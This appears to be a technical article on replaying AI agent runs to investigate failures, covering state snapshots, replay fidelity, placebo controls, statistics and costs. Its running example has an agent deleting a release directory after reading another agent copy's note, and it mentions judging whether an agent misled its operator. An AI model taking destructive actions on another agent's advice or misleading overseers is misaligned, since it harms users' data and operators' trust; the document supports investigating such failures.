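But much of this is an argument against relying on one greedy answer, which deterministic software doesn't require. Joshi and colleagues define identical-bit inference as excluding sampling, whereas vLLM's example uses temperature 0.7 and seed 42. Investigators can run 20 replays with different seeds, get 20 different continuations, and repeat each one exactly.

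Repeatability is useful even when the question is about rates. If the agent deletes the directory in only one of the 20 replays, repeatable inference lets investigators rerun that replay with more detailed logging and see where the agent went wrong. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bit-identical inference extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits. Thinking Machines also argues that even a little extra randomness can hide real bugs in a system that is already random.

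Deterministic inference also helps investigators check their own procedure. If the original agent ran in deterministic mode with a known seed, an unedited replay on the same set-up should match it exactly. If it doesn't, investigators can rule out the model's arithmetic and look for something in the agent's surroundings that they failed to restore.

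## Can the agent's surroundings be restored as well?

An agent's surroundings are everything outside the model and its context that can affect what happens next. Investigators can restore most of a server they control, sometimes in a few milliseconds, but they can't return another company's website to an earlier state or make someone forget an email. A restoration can look complete and still leave something out, so they need to test it against the original run.

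### What has to be restored

To put one of the seven servers back to step 14, investigators need more than its files.

| Part of the surroundings | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Files | The agent finds that release-old has already gone |
| Databases | A list of active releases includes later changes |
| Running processes | The web server still uses settings that it loaded after step 14 |
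| Credentials | The agent's login has expired, so a tool returns an error |
| Clock | Every release looks weeks older than it did in the original run |
| Random-number position | A tool that failed the first time now works |
| Network services | A download page offers a newer version |
| Other agents | The shared file contains notes that nobody had written by step 14 |

All of these have to come from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files leaves running programs holding the contents of files that no longer exist, while restoring only the programs leaves them working on files that have since changed.

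The agent's context has to match the server too. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested mismatches in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, music, payments and so on. The experiment separately varied whether the agent saw a success or a failure message for a change and whether the database contained that change. When the change was missing, agents that saw the success message did 17 points worse than agents that saw the failure message. Investigators who restore the context and the server to different steps could therefore cause a new failure.

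### Re-running commands or loading a snapshot

One way to restore the server is to start from a clean copy and rerun the agent's recorded commands without calling the model. Gonuguntla (2026) did this 708 times with coding agents in *The Replay Gap*. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% gave the same return code, which indicates whether a command succeeded. This is good evidence that the method works for self-contained coding tasks, although a command can succeed both times and leave different files.

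Re-execution is less reliable when a command depends on the date or the outside world. A command that deletes files older than seven days may delete more of them a month later, and one that installs the newest version of a program may install a different version. If the original command sent an email, running it again sends another. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists duplicated side effects like this among the ways recovery by replay goes wrong.

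The alternative is to load a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the server's state. CRIU, a free Linux tool, saves running programs along with their memory and open files. Other systems save an entire virtual machine. Both approaches normally save far more than has changed. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

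Their system, DeltaBox, saves only the changes. It stores files in layers. To take a snapshot, it makes the current layer read-only and puts an empty one on top, where all later changes go. To restore the snapshot, it switches back to the earlier layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new one from it, and the two share memory until one of them changes something. Dong and colleagues measured these average times:

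| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy files and re-run commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Copy files and save processes with CRIU | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

For an investigation, even the slowest method is fast enough. Eighty restorations at 14.2 seconds each take about 19 minutes, and nearly half of that is spent restarting the agent software and reloading its indexes. Speed matters more for taking snapshots, because a company that wants to replay from any step has to take them all the time, before anything has gone wrong. DeltaBox takes them while the agent waits for the model's reply, so they don't slow the agent down.

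Investigators need to check what a snapshot covers. DeltaBox restores files in the agent's task folder but not elsewhere on the machine, so it would bring back release-old only if the directory was in that folder. Some tools save even less. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), the Fork-Explore-Commit system gives each copy of an agent its own files but doesn't copy running programs. Checkpoints in agent frameworks such as LangChain mostly save the conversation and the workflow's progress. Rewinding a conversation doesn't undo a database update, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian*.

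Web browsers are harder to restore because much of a page's state exists only in memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method that includes this memory in snapshots but closes the browser's network connections when restoring, so that each copy can open its own. It also compares what the agent sees before and after restoring, but warns that passing these tests doesn't prove the two states are the same.

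### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment shows how a snapshot can pass a strict test and still be wrong. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment whose tools can fail at random, and set the failure rate to 5% and then 20%. A fixed script determined every action and retried any failed call. No model was involved, so any difference between two runs had to come from the surroundings.

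They took snapshots at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies' *hashes*, short codes calculated from the saved data that change if the data changes, all matched. They then let the copies continue and compared them with the live run, which had continued from the same point without a restoration. They counted a pair of runs as divergent if different calls failed or the final states differed.

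| Comparison | Diverged at 5% failure rate | Diverged at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Re-executed commands with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the random stream's position, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The environment took a number from a random stream at each tool call to decide whether the call failed. The restored copies had the right seed, but the snapshot didn't record how many numbers the live run had already used. Suppose a call fails when its number is below 0.20, and the stream begins 0.61, 0.12, 0.85, 0.07, 0.43. The live run uses three numbers before the snapshot, so its next call gets 0.07 and fails, and the one after gets 0.43 and succeeds. A restored copy starts again at the beginning of the stream, so its next call gets 0.61 and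 succeeds, and the one after gets 0.12 and fails.

All five copies start at 0.61, so they agree with one another, and comparing them could never reveal the fault. The hashes didn't detect it either, because a hash covers only what is in the snapshot. The shared seed hardly helped, since with unrelated random numbers Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected 45% and 84% of the runs to diverge, close to the 38% and 83% they observed. Re-executing the commands avoided the problem because it used up the right number of random draws.

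Comparing only the outcomes would also have missed the fault, because the script retried until its calls succeeded and the final grade never differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether the different failures would change a model's behaviour, but those failures easily could, since an agent might respond to an error by retrying, switching to another tool or giving up.

They propose that researchers publish a *replay certificate* with any claim based on a restored state. It reports how often unedited replays match a reference run, which gives a *replay agreement rate*:

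replay agreement rate = unedited replays that match the reference / unedited replays attempted

Restoring the stream's position raised the rate from 15/24 (about 63%) to 100% at the lower failure rate and from 4/24 (about 17%) to 100% at the higher one. The reference has to be the live run or a separate run rebuilt from the live run's commands, because another restored copy may have the same fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to decide in advance what rate is good enough. They reviewed earlier replay methods and found none that had been reported with the rate needed to support its claims.

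A high rate applies only to what the test covered. In a separate check on AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using a version in memory. It gave no error message, and only a comparison of the restored data with the saved data revealed the problem.

### What counts as a match

The agreement rate also depends on what investigators compare. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o-based agent, twice in each of two set-ups. The first set-up used the original run's declared settings, including its random seed. The second also reset the random generator to that seed before every step.

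The strictest test required a replay to match the original's printed output, database changes and verdict from AppWorld's automatic grader. 42 runs passed with the declared settings, and 68 passed with the resets. Most of that gap disappeared when Liu and Lu compared less of this information.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, database and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 | 26 |
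| Database and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 0 |

Of the 29 runs that failed the strictest test with the declared settings, 25 first differed in text about when a login token would expire. (A login token is a code that an app issues to show that a user has logged in.) When Liu and Lu let these replays continue, 24 ended with the right database contents and verdict, and the other ran out of time. The remaining four had real differences in the phone app's data, including its password-reset codes, but still got the same verdict.

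This doesn't make the looser comparisons better, because Liu and Lu were repeating fixed code that ignored the expiry times. A live agent would have read them and might have responded differently.

Even the strictest test can miss a difference that matters later. One run passed it in both set-ups, although its 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens with the declared settings and the same token every time with the resets. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one to add to a music playlist. This worked with the declared settings, but with the resets the app rejected the request because the first token was the same one they had just cancelled.

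The timing of the comparison can also matter. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after the grader ran, only 35 and 58 runs would have passed the strictest test, because the grader had changed which database the export software read.

A claim that a replay "matched" means little unless investigators say what they compared and when. For the seven servers, they might report that the release directories, the web server's settings and the output of every command matched just before step 14. A matching final outcome, such as the deletion of release-old, would be much weaker evidence that they had restored the servers properly.

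### When the agent leaves the recorded path

Even if the surroundings are restored correctly at step 14, the log may be of little use once the note is removed. It has no results for new commands, and its stored results may be wrong for the new run. Suppose the original agent deleted release-old at step 18 and listed the directories at step 20. If the agent keeps release-old in the new run and then lists the directories, the stored result will wrongly omit it.

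Runs can separate quickly. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it used live websites. They took a valid action that the agent had chosen, removed it from the list of available actions and let the agent continue. To compare the resulting page with the original one, they divided the number of distinct words on both pages by the number on either:

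similarity = words on both pages / words on either page

The similarity fell from 1 to 0.52 after one step, and the agent chose the same next action as before in only 28% of cases. Over the next two steps, the similarity was 0.63 and 0.67. Some of the fall was inevitable, because the agent couldn't repeat its original choice. Aghzal and colleagues don't report any unedited re-runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the edit and how much from changes in the websites or the model's own variation. Removing a note would leave the agent free to do what it did before, so the pages or files might stay similar for longer.

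Gonuguntla did include unedited re-runs. She restored coding agents about 30% of the way through their tasks and continued some with the same model and some with a different one. She counted the stored log as valid until the first command that differed. When the model changed, the log was valid for only 3–8% of the remaining steps. When the same model continued without an edit, the log was valid for 27% of the steps for one model and 74% for the other. This measure is strict because even a harmless change in a command's wording ends the match, but it shows that a log can stop matching a re-run even if investigators change nothing.

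She also tested ignoring the problem and predicting the result of a model switch from the new model's own stored run on the task. This method missed all three successes that occurred and predicted two that didn't. Gonuguntla cautions that five cases are very few.

### Stored answers, simulated tools and live sandboxes

One of the three main ways investigators can get tool results for the continuation is to reuse stored answers. These are exact and take few resources to reuse, but they suit only requests whose answers can't have changed, such as reading a manual page.

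A language model can simulate a tool and answer any request, but it may lose track of earlier changes. For example, it might still list a file five steps after the agent deleted it. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) calls such simulators unreliable for this reason. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests them one step at a time by giving a model the current state and an action, then comparing its answer with one calculated by a program. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses fixed rules to reject invalid requests and a trained model to answer valid ones, and it stores real and simulated answers for reuse.

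Simulated tools written as ordinary code track changes more reliably but take more effort to build. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked 14 of them against 50 real interactions with Lark, a workplace app, after putting each simulator into the state the real app had been in. The coded tools reproduced the app's specific error codes, whereas a baseline simulator gave generic error messages. An agent may use the details of an error to decide what to do next, so generic messages could change a replay.

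A live sandbox runs the real software in an isolated copy of the server. It is the best choice for the seven servers because it can hold the files and run both the commands and the web server. *ReplayRCA* (2026) goes further by using an office environment built for replay, with deterministic tools, and verifies that each restoration worked. Investigators will often need a mixture, such as a live sandbox for the server and a simulator for an outside payment service.

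### Actions that can't be undone

Restoring a sandbox doesn't reverse what the agent did outside it. Some systems deal with this through *compensating actions*, which cancel the effect of earlier ones. Planarian, built by Guo and colleagues, passes the agent's database requests through an intermediate program. The program saves the affected rows before each change and undoes the changes in reverse order to go back.

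Undoing an action often requires information saved before the action happens. *CoAgent* (2026) makes each tool prepare its own undo, for example by copying a database before deleting it. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) records every outside call before sending it, so a crash can't leave an effect with no record. It treats a payment as reversible by a refund. A confirmation email can't be reversed, but the system can hold it back because the program doesn't need a reply to continue.

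Compensation doesn't always bring back the earlier situation. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes cases where a system cancels an effect after something outside the system has already reacted to it. If the company restores release-old, its website will work again, but a monitoring service may already have woken an engineer. It may also be unclear whether there is anything to cancel, because a flight may or may not be booked when the booking request times out.

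Undo systems can also change the agent's behaviour. Planarian rejects any request that it can't reverse, so in a replay it might reject a request that succeeded in the original episode. The replay would then differ from the original by that rejection as well as the missing note.

For an investigation, it is safer to keep the replay away from real services altogether. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) recommends isolation or a reproducible emulator for live services and irreversible actions. For instance, a stand-in mail server can accept and record the agent's messages without delivering them. The investigators should replace the agent's passwords and tokens with ones that work only in the sandbox, because a replayed agent with the original credentials could delete release-old from the real server again.

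### What the other agents do

The other six copies are part of each agent's surroundings. If the investigators replay only one copy, they can reuse the others' recorded notes, but they must still decide when each note appears. Suppose another copy added a note at 10:42, between steps 16 and 17 of the original run. The replayed agent may reach step 17 at 10:40. If the investigators release the note at its original time, the agent won't see it at step 17. If they release it by step number, it appears two minutes early. Either rule is defensible, but they should use the same one in every run, including the unedited ones.

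To regenerate the others' replies, investigators have to restore all seven servers and the shared file to one consistent moment. Suppose they have a snapshot of the first copy's server from 10:03 and one of the shared file from 10:05, and the copy wrote its note at 10:04. The restored file then contains a note that the restored copy hasn't written yet. The copy may write the note a second time, or read it and mistake it for another agent's advice. Planarian avoids this for a single agent by waiting for unfinished calls to complete, blocking new ones and freezing the agent's programs until it has saved everything. The company would have to do the same for the whole fleet, or later choose snapshots that are consistent with each other.

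Planarian's guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the services an agent uses, which isn't true of a shared notes file. Each replay of the group therefore needs its own copy of the file, or notes from one replay will end up in another. Twenty replays of a group of seven agents need 20 copies of the file and 140 restored servers, though not all at once.

Simulating the other copies with a different model would save little, since the investigators already have the real agent and can run it. Simulating people is more useful. If the original agent asked the operator a question at step 16 and the replayed agent asks a different one, the recorded answer won't fit. The investigators can have a model play the operator, or send the same neutral reply to every question, such as "Use your judgement." A reply that mentions release-old would give the agent information that the original operator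 never gave it.

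## How many re-runs are needed, and against which controls?

Once investigators can restore a server to step 14, they can continue from there as often as they like. In distributional replay, they run many continuations with the note and many without it, then compare how often the agent deletes release-old.

### Why the original run can't be the control

Investigators should run replays both with and without the note, rather than use the original episode as the control, because they picked that episode for its bad outcome. Suppose the agent deletes the directory in 30% of runs whether or not it sees the note. A single replay without the note will leave the directory intact 70% of the time, and each time, comparing it with the original episode will wrongly suggest that the note caused the deletion.

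Luan and colleagues saw the same effect in reverse. They took 54 runs in which a multi-agent system had succeeded and re-ran each task three times from the start, with nothing changed. Of the 162 re-runs, 85 failed. Failures reversed less often, with three unchanged re-runs rescuing only 6.9% of the 536 failed tasks. These systems had originally failed at most tasks, so a success was more likely than a failure to have been luck. With an agent that usually succeeds, many failures would disappear on an unchanged re-run.

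### Leaving the cause in place

The proper control is a *placebo replay*, which restores and continues the episode in the same way as the counterfactual replay but leaves the suspected cause in place. Its results reflect both the agent's ordinary chance of doing better the second time and any disturbance from the restart itself.

*ReplayRCA* is a benchmark that includes a placebo in every score. Its agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. A second model, the diagnoser, reads a failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The software restores the shop to that step by re-executing the earlier actions, and checks that every tool reply matches the record byte for byte. It then carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone. The software runs this procedure five times with the replacement and, as the placebo,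 five times with the agent's own action at the same step.

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The benchmark uses only persistent failures. Agents retried each of 124 failed tasks twice, and 78 failures counted as systematic because the agent failed at least two of its three attempts. The researchers then restarted each of those runs five times, just before the first irreversible action and without changing it. They kept the 62 that succeeded at most once. The other 16 recovered too often without a correction for a later success to show that a correction had worked.

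Even among the 62, replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. Many of those steps probably came early enough for the agent to avoid its mistake. Without this placebo, researchers could have credited such recoveries to a diagnoser.

The best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. A placebo can also show that a correction did harm. In one run, seven diagnosers rewrote an email at step 43 and raised the success rate from one in five to five in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, whereas three had succeeded with the placebo at that step.

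Many benchmarks instead score a diagnosis by whether it names the same step as a human or model label. When the label was the step most often chosen by the other models, GPT-6 Astra ranked first, agreeing on 87% of the runs, but it ranked only eighth on causal repair. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. The repair ranking is itself uncertain, since none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

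### Three arms for the note

A removal test on the seven servers needs at least three arms, shown here with invented results.

| Arm | What the agent finds in the shared file | Deletions in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The original note | 12 |
| Neutral replacement | An equally long note about something harmless | 4 |
| Removal | No note | 3 |

Comparing the placebo and removal arms gives the note's effect. The neutral arm tests whether that effect came from the note's content or from the file having less in it. The placebo arm also gives the replay agreement rate without extra runs.

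Everything else should be the same in all three arms, including the number of steps the agent has left. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from many points in 47 failed runs. The agents had a limit of 100 steps, so one restarted at step 60 had 40 left, and 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers gave the agents the full 100 steps again in ten of the runs, the largest fall in the chance of success appeared later in four of them, so a shortage of steps explained some of what had looked like late mistakes.

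The investigators should also alternate between arms rather than finish one before starting the next, so that a change in server load or a model update affects every arm alike.

### Twelve deletions against three

The agent deletes the directory in 60% of the placebo runs and 15% of the removal runs, a difference of 45 points. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval as follows:

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.136

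interval = 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.136 ≈ 0.18 to 0.72

This formula is rough with only 20 runs per arm. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates works better for small samples and gives a range of 15 to 66 points. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.008, meaning that if the note made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear about 0.8% of the time.

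The investigators can be fairly confident that the note affected this copy's behavior, but they don't know by how much. They also can't tell from the rates alone whether the note caused the one deletion that actually happened, because the rates describe repeated runs from step 14.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on how large an effect the investigators want to be able to detect. A common standard is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of runs in each arm is

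n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two arms.

| Rate with the note | Rate without it | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 15 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 60% | 45% | 170 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 3% | 1% | 765 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, and Fisher's exact test needs about 20 runs per arm in the first row. Rare behaviour takes many runs to study because most runs contain none of it. If an agent does something harmful in 3% of runs, a set of 20 replays will include no harmful runs more than half the time.

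More runs from one episode don't help much with a question about many episodes. When *ReplayRCA* rescored its results with one continuation instead of five, a model's score moved by only 3.2 points on average. The failures varied far more, and *ReplayRCA* estimates that reliably separating two models 10 points apart would take about 84 failures. If the company wants to know how the note affected the whole fleet, it should therefore spread the replays over all six copies, because even a hundred runs from one copy would reveal little about the other five.

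### What the runs cost

An agent sends its whole context with every call, so long episodes use far more input than output. Suppose the context is 20,000 tokens long when the agent has read the file, and grows by 1,000 tokens with each of the 36 remaining calls. The average call then sends 37,500 tokens, and one replay uses

36 × 37,500 = 1.35 million input tokens

If the agent writes 500 tokens per call, it also produces 18,000 output tokens.

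Prices vary widely between models. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one replay costs about $2.88. If the service charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, the cost falls to about 50 cents, because nearly all of each context repeats the previous one.

| Test | Replays | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
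| Three arms of 20 | 60 | 81 million | $173 | $31 |
| Two arms of 765 | 1,530 | 2.1 billion | $4,400 | $790 |

Testing a common behaviour therefore costs little compared with the investigators' own time. For comparison, all the work for *ReplayRCA*, including development and pilots, used 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens, which would cost about $3,050 at the same assumed prices without caching.

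### Finding the step that settled the outcome

When investigators don't know which input to suspect, they can restart the agent at each step in turn and see where the outcome became hard to change. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah resamples one decision from the same model, changes nothing else, and lets the agent continue many times.

The difficulty is that redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Take some invented results for the steps after the agent has read the note:

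| Step redrawn | What the agent originally did there | Deletions in 20 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Listed the directories | 12 |
| 16 | Decided to delete release-old | 11 |
| 17 | Checked how much space it would free | 20 |
| 18 | Deleted release-old | 20 |

When the agent restarts from step 15, where it lists the directories, it also redoes step 16, where it decides to delete one of them. Only for this reason does listing the directories look about as important as the decision to delete. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, which he calls the *point of commitment*. Here it is step 16.

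Which step the investigators name depends partly on how many continuations they run. If redrawing step 17 would save the directory one time in 50, they would probably miss the effect with 20 continuations, but with 2,000 they would see it and name step 17 instead.

A placebo replay is also a redraw with nothing changed. *ReplayRCA* subtracts its success rate as background, whereas Shah uses that rate to measure how uncertain the outcome still was. Such redraws can show that the agent committed itself at step 16, but not that the note persuaded it. The investigators still have to remove the note to test that.

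*Before the Fall*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, compares a restart from the middle with a fresh start:

Δ = failure rate from the midpoint − failure rate from the beginning

If both rates are high, the agent was likely to fail from the outset, and the steps along the way need little explanation. If only the midpoint rate is high, something in the prefix made failure likely. Of 25 natural failures by small local models, 13 showed this second pattern and five were likely from the outset. The other seven gave unstable results, and the paper argues for reporting them as uncertain rather than assigning each one a root cause.

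On the seven servers, a high failure rate in re-runs that start from the beginning with an empty notes file would suggest that the instruction causes the failures. A higher rate in re-runs that start from step 15 would not by itself show that the note is responsible, because the agent also did other things before that step.

### When two steps share the blame

Redrawing one step at a time gives misleading results when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tested this on a synthetic example with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if both of the first two go wrong. The total he reports implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of a bad outcome is then:

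| Steps held as they were in the failed run | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| The first only | 0.30 |
| The second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Together, the two mistakes raise the chance by 0.91, from 0.09 to 1. But redrawing either one while holding the other fixed lowers it by 0.70, so the two separate effects add up to 1.40.

The *Shapley value* avoids this double counting by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed in place. If the first step comes before the second, fixing it adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. If it comes after, fixing it adds 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Its share is therefore

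(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The second step gets the same share, so the two shares total 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant third step.

This shows that the estimator works when the true answer is known and the steps are simple. A real episode has dozens of steps, which can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so the software samples some of the orders. Keeping a later step fixed after changing an earlier one can also produce nonsense, for example if the agent deletes a directory it no longer has any reason to know about.

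*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) searches for every minimal set of events, up to a chosen size, that would together repair a failure. This may be more useful than a list of shares to a company deciding what to fix, since shares don't show which repairs would be sufficient.

### Choosing where to spend replays

Testing every step of a long episode with 20 or more runs would be wasteful. Shen and colleagues used a schedule that concentrates the runs where the chance of success seems to fall:

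1. Run eight continuations from every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50.
2. If success falls by at least 25 points between two neighbouring checkpoints, test the step halfway between them. Keep halving until the fall lies between consecutive steps.
3. Bring the steps on either side of the largest fall up to 32 runs each.
4. Find the earliest step after which the chance of success stays below 15%, using 24 runs at the points that matter.

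This still took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, 55 of them for a separate test of model judges. In simulations based on the measured results, the schedule without those 55 found the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Leaving out the extra continuations in stage 3 nearly halved the total but reduced exact hits to 16%. Using fewer checkpoints cut the total by about a sixth without reducing accuracy.

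In 30 of the 47 failures, there was no single decisive step. The agent's chance of success fell gradually, and no one drop made up half of the loss. Stage 4 is more reliable in these cases because it identifies when the run was effectively lost and doesn't have to choose between several small drops.

Asking a model to read the log and suggest a step is much cheaper. Shen and colleagues paid $53 in total for five models to label 57 runs, but the labels were unreliable. Of the 95 steps they tested that the four main judges had marked as the first mistake, 64 produced no drop in the measured chance of success. In one run, success dropped from 9 of 32 continuations to none at step 6, when the agent began looking in the wrong part of the code, but three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its mistaken diagnosis. In simulation, starting the search from a judge's label reduced the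 number of continuations needed only from 276 to about 255.

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small statistical model to predict which events would matter most if removed. It uses 13 features, such as how many later events depend on an event and whether it wrote to memory. On types of episode absent from the training data, the model's top five predictions included 93% of the events it was meant to find. A method that ran replays found 91%, using 11.8 replays per episode.

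That is a large saving, though training the model requires many replays first. The replays were deterministic, and most of the episodes came from adapted question-answering, reasoning and coding datasets. Cha and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over fully to working agents. The safest use for such a predictor is to draw up a shortlist for investigators to test with real replays.

Early stopping also saves runs, and its simplest form ends each replay once the outcome is clear. If the investigators count only deletions within ten calls of reading the file, each replay in the cost example needs about 245,000 input tokens instead of 1.35 million. They should fix the cut-off in advance and use it in every arm, or they could miss agents that delete the directory later.

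Investigators can also stop the whole test early if they plan the checks in advance and use a threshold stricter than 0.05 at each. With two planned checks, a threshold of about 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. Checking five times at equal intervals and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 would raise that rate to about 14%. Suppose that, at the first of two checks, the agent has deleted the directory in 8 of 10 placebo runs and 1 of 10 removal runs. The p-value is about 0.005, so the investigators can stop. If the counts were 6 and 1, the p-value would be about 0.057 and they should continue.

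### Testing many suspects

Suppose the shared file contains 20 notes and none of them affects the agent. If the investigators test each note at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks guilty is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The *Holm correction*, which *ReplayRCA* uses, deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The result of 12 deletions against 3, with a p-value of 0.008, is convincing if the investigators suspected that note from the start, but it would not pass as the best of 20 results. Detecting a fall from 60% to 15% takes about 28 runs per arm at the stricter first threshold, up from about 15.

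Picking the most striking of many results also tends to exaggerate the effect. Shen and colleagues chose points where a fresh start looked better than continuing. Based on earlier runs, they expected fresh starts to succeed 45% of the time, but only 39% of 240 new runs succeeded. They attributed the gap to selection, because the chosen points included tasks whose first few runs had been lucky. Investigators can avoid this problem by using one batch of replays to find a suspected cause and a new batch to measure its effect.

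### When a model decides the outcome

A short program can check whether release-old still exists. A person or another model usually has to judge vaguer outcomes, such as whether an agent tried to mislead its operator. Shah prefers fixed rules wherever the result has to be trusted, because a model judge adds its own errors.

Luan and colleagues used a model to judge whether a re-run had reproduced the original failure, then audited 72 of its verdicts. They confirmed five errors, all reproductions the model had missed, and could not settle three other verdicts. After weighting the sample to represent all the verdicts, they estimated an error rate of 3.3%, or at most about 7% if the unsettled cases were errors too.

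Judging errors that are equally common in every arm make an effect look smaller. Suppose a judge misses 10% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. True rates of 60% and 15% then appear as 56% and about 18%, which shrinks the difference from 45 points to 38. Error rates that differ between arms are worse because they can make an effect appear where there is none. A judge who sees the note in the transcript might be more likely to call the agent's behaviour harmful, so the investigators should hide the note and anything else that reveals the arm.

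Measuring rare behaviour requires an especially accurate judge. If 1% of runs are bad and the judge flags 2% of the good ones, about two in three flagged runs are false alarms. A person should then read every flagged run, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many bad runs the judge missed.

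## Can a replay say what this particular run would have done?

Suppose one of the six copies deletes release-old in 60% of replays with the note and in 15% without it. The note raises the rate of deletion. But a customer who lost data on that server may want to know whether this copy would have kept the directory if the note hadn't been there. The two rates only partly answer that question, because it is about one run that has already happened.

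### Two explanations for the same rates

Imagine that chance has already fixed how the agent would act in each run, both with the note and without it. Here are two invented ways in which 100 such runs could divide:

| What the agent would do | If the note never prevents a deletion | If the note sometimes prevents one |
|---|---|---|
| Delete either way | 15 | 0 |
| Delete only with the note | 45 | 60 |
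| Delete only without the note | 0 | 15 |
| Keep the directory either way | 40 | 25 |

A note could prevent a deletion by making the agent suspicious enough to check. Both columns show 60 deletions with the note and 15 without it. If the note never prevents a deletion, the 15 runs that end in deletion without it would also end in deletion with it, so the note was necessary for the other 45 of the 60. If the note sometimes prevents a deletion, it could have been necessary for all 60.

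The *probability of necessity*, or PN, is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both did happen. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out what the two rates reveal about it. If p₁ is the rate with the note and p₀ is the lower rate without it, then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀) / p₁

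For this copy, the lower bound is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75. The other formula gives 0.85 / 0.60 ≈ 1.42, so the upper bound is 1. The chance that the copy would have spared the directory is between 75% and 100%.

These bounds assume that the note's presence is as good as randomly assigned, so that nothing affected both it and the deletion. Replays from step 14 meet this condition because the investigators decide which runs contain the note. In the original run, the note was in the file before the model drew the random numbers for its next steps, so those numbers can't have influenced whether it was there.

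### Why more runs don't close the gap

Every replay either contains the note or doesn't, so no replay shows what the same randomness would have produced both with and without it. More runs give better estimates of the two rates, but they can't show which column of the table is correct, because both columns match those rates exactly.

With 20 runs per arm, sampling error means that the lower bound could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.92. With 2,000 per arm, it would be between about 0.72 and 0.78, but the upper bound would still be 1. Even with perfect estimates, the gap between the bounds is

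the smaller of p₀ and (1 − p₁), divided by p₁

which is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 here. It disappears only if the agent never deletes the directory without the note or always deletes it with the note. An agent that decodes greedily on a deterministic server always does the same thing, so a single replay is enough.

The gap also disappears if we assume that the note never prevents a deletion, which Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*. PN then equals the lower bound of 0.75, but the replay rates can't confirm the assumption.

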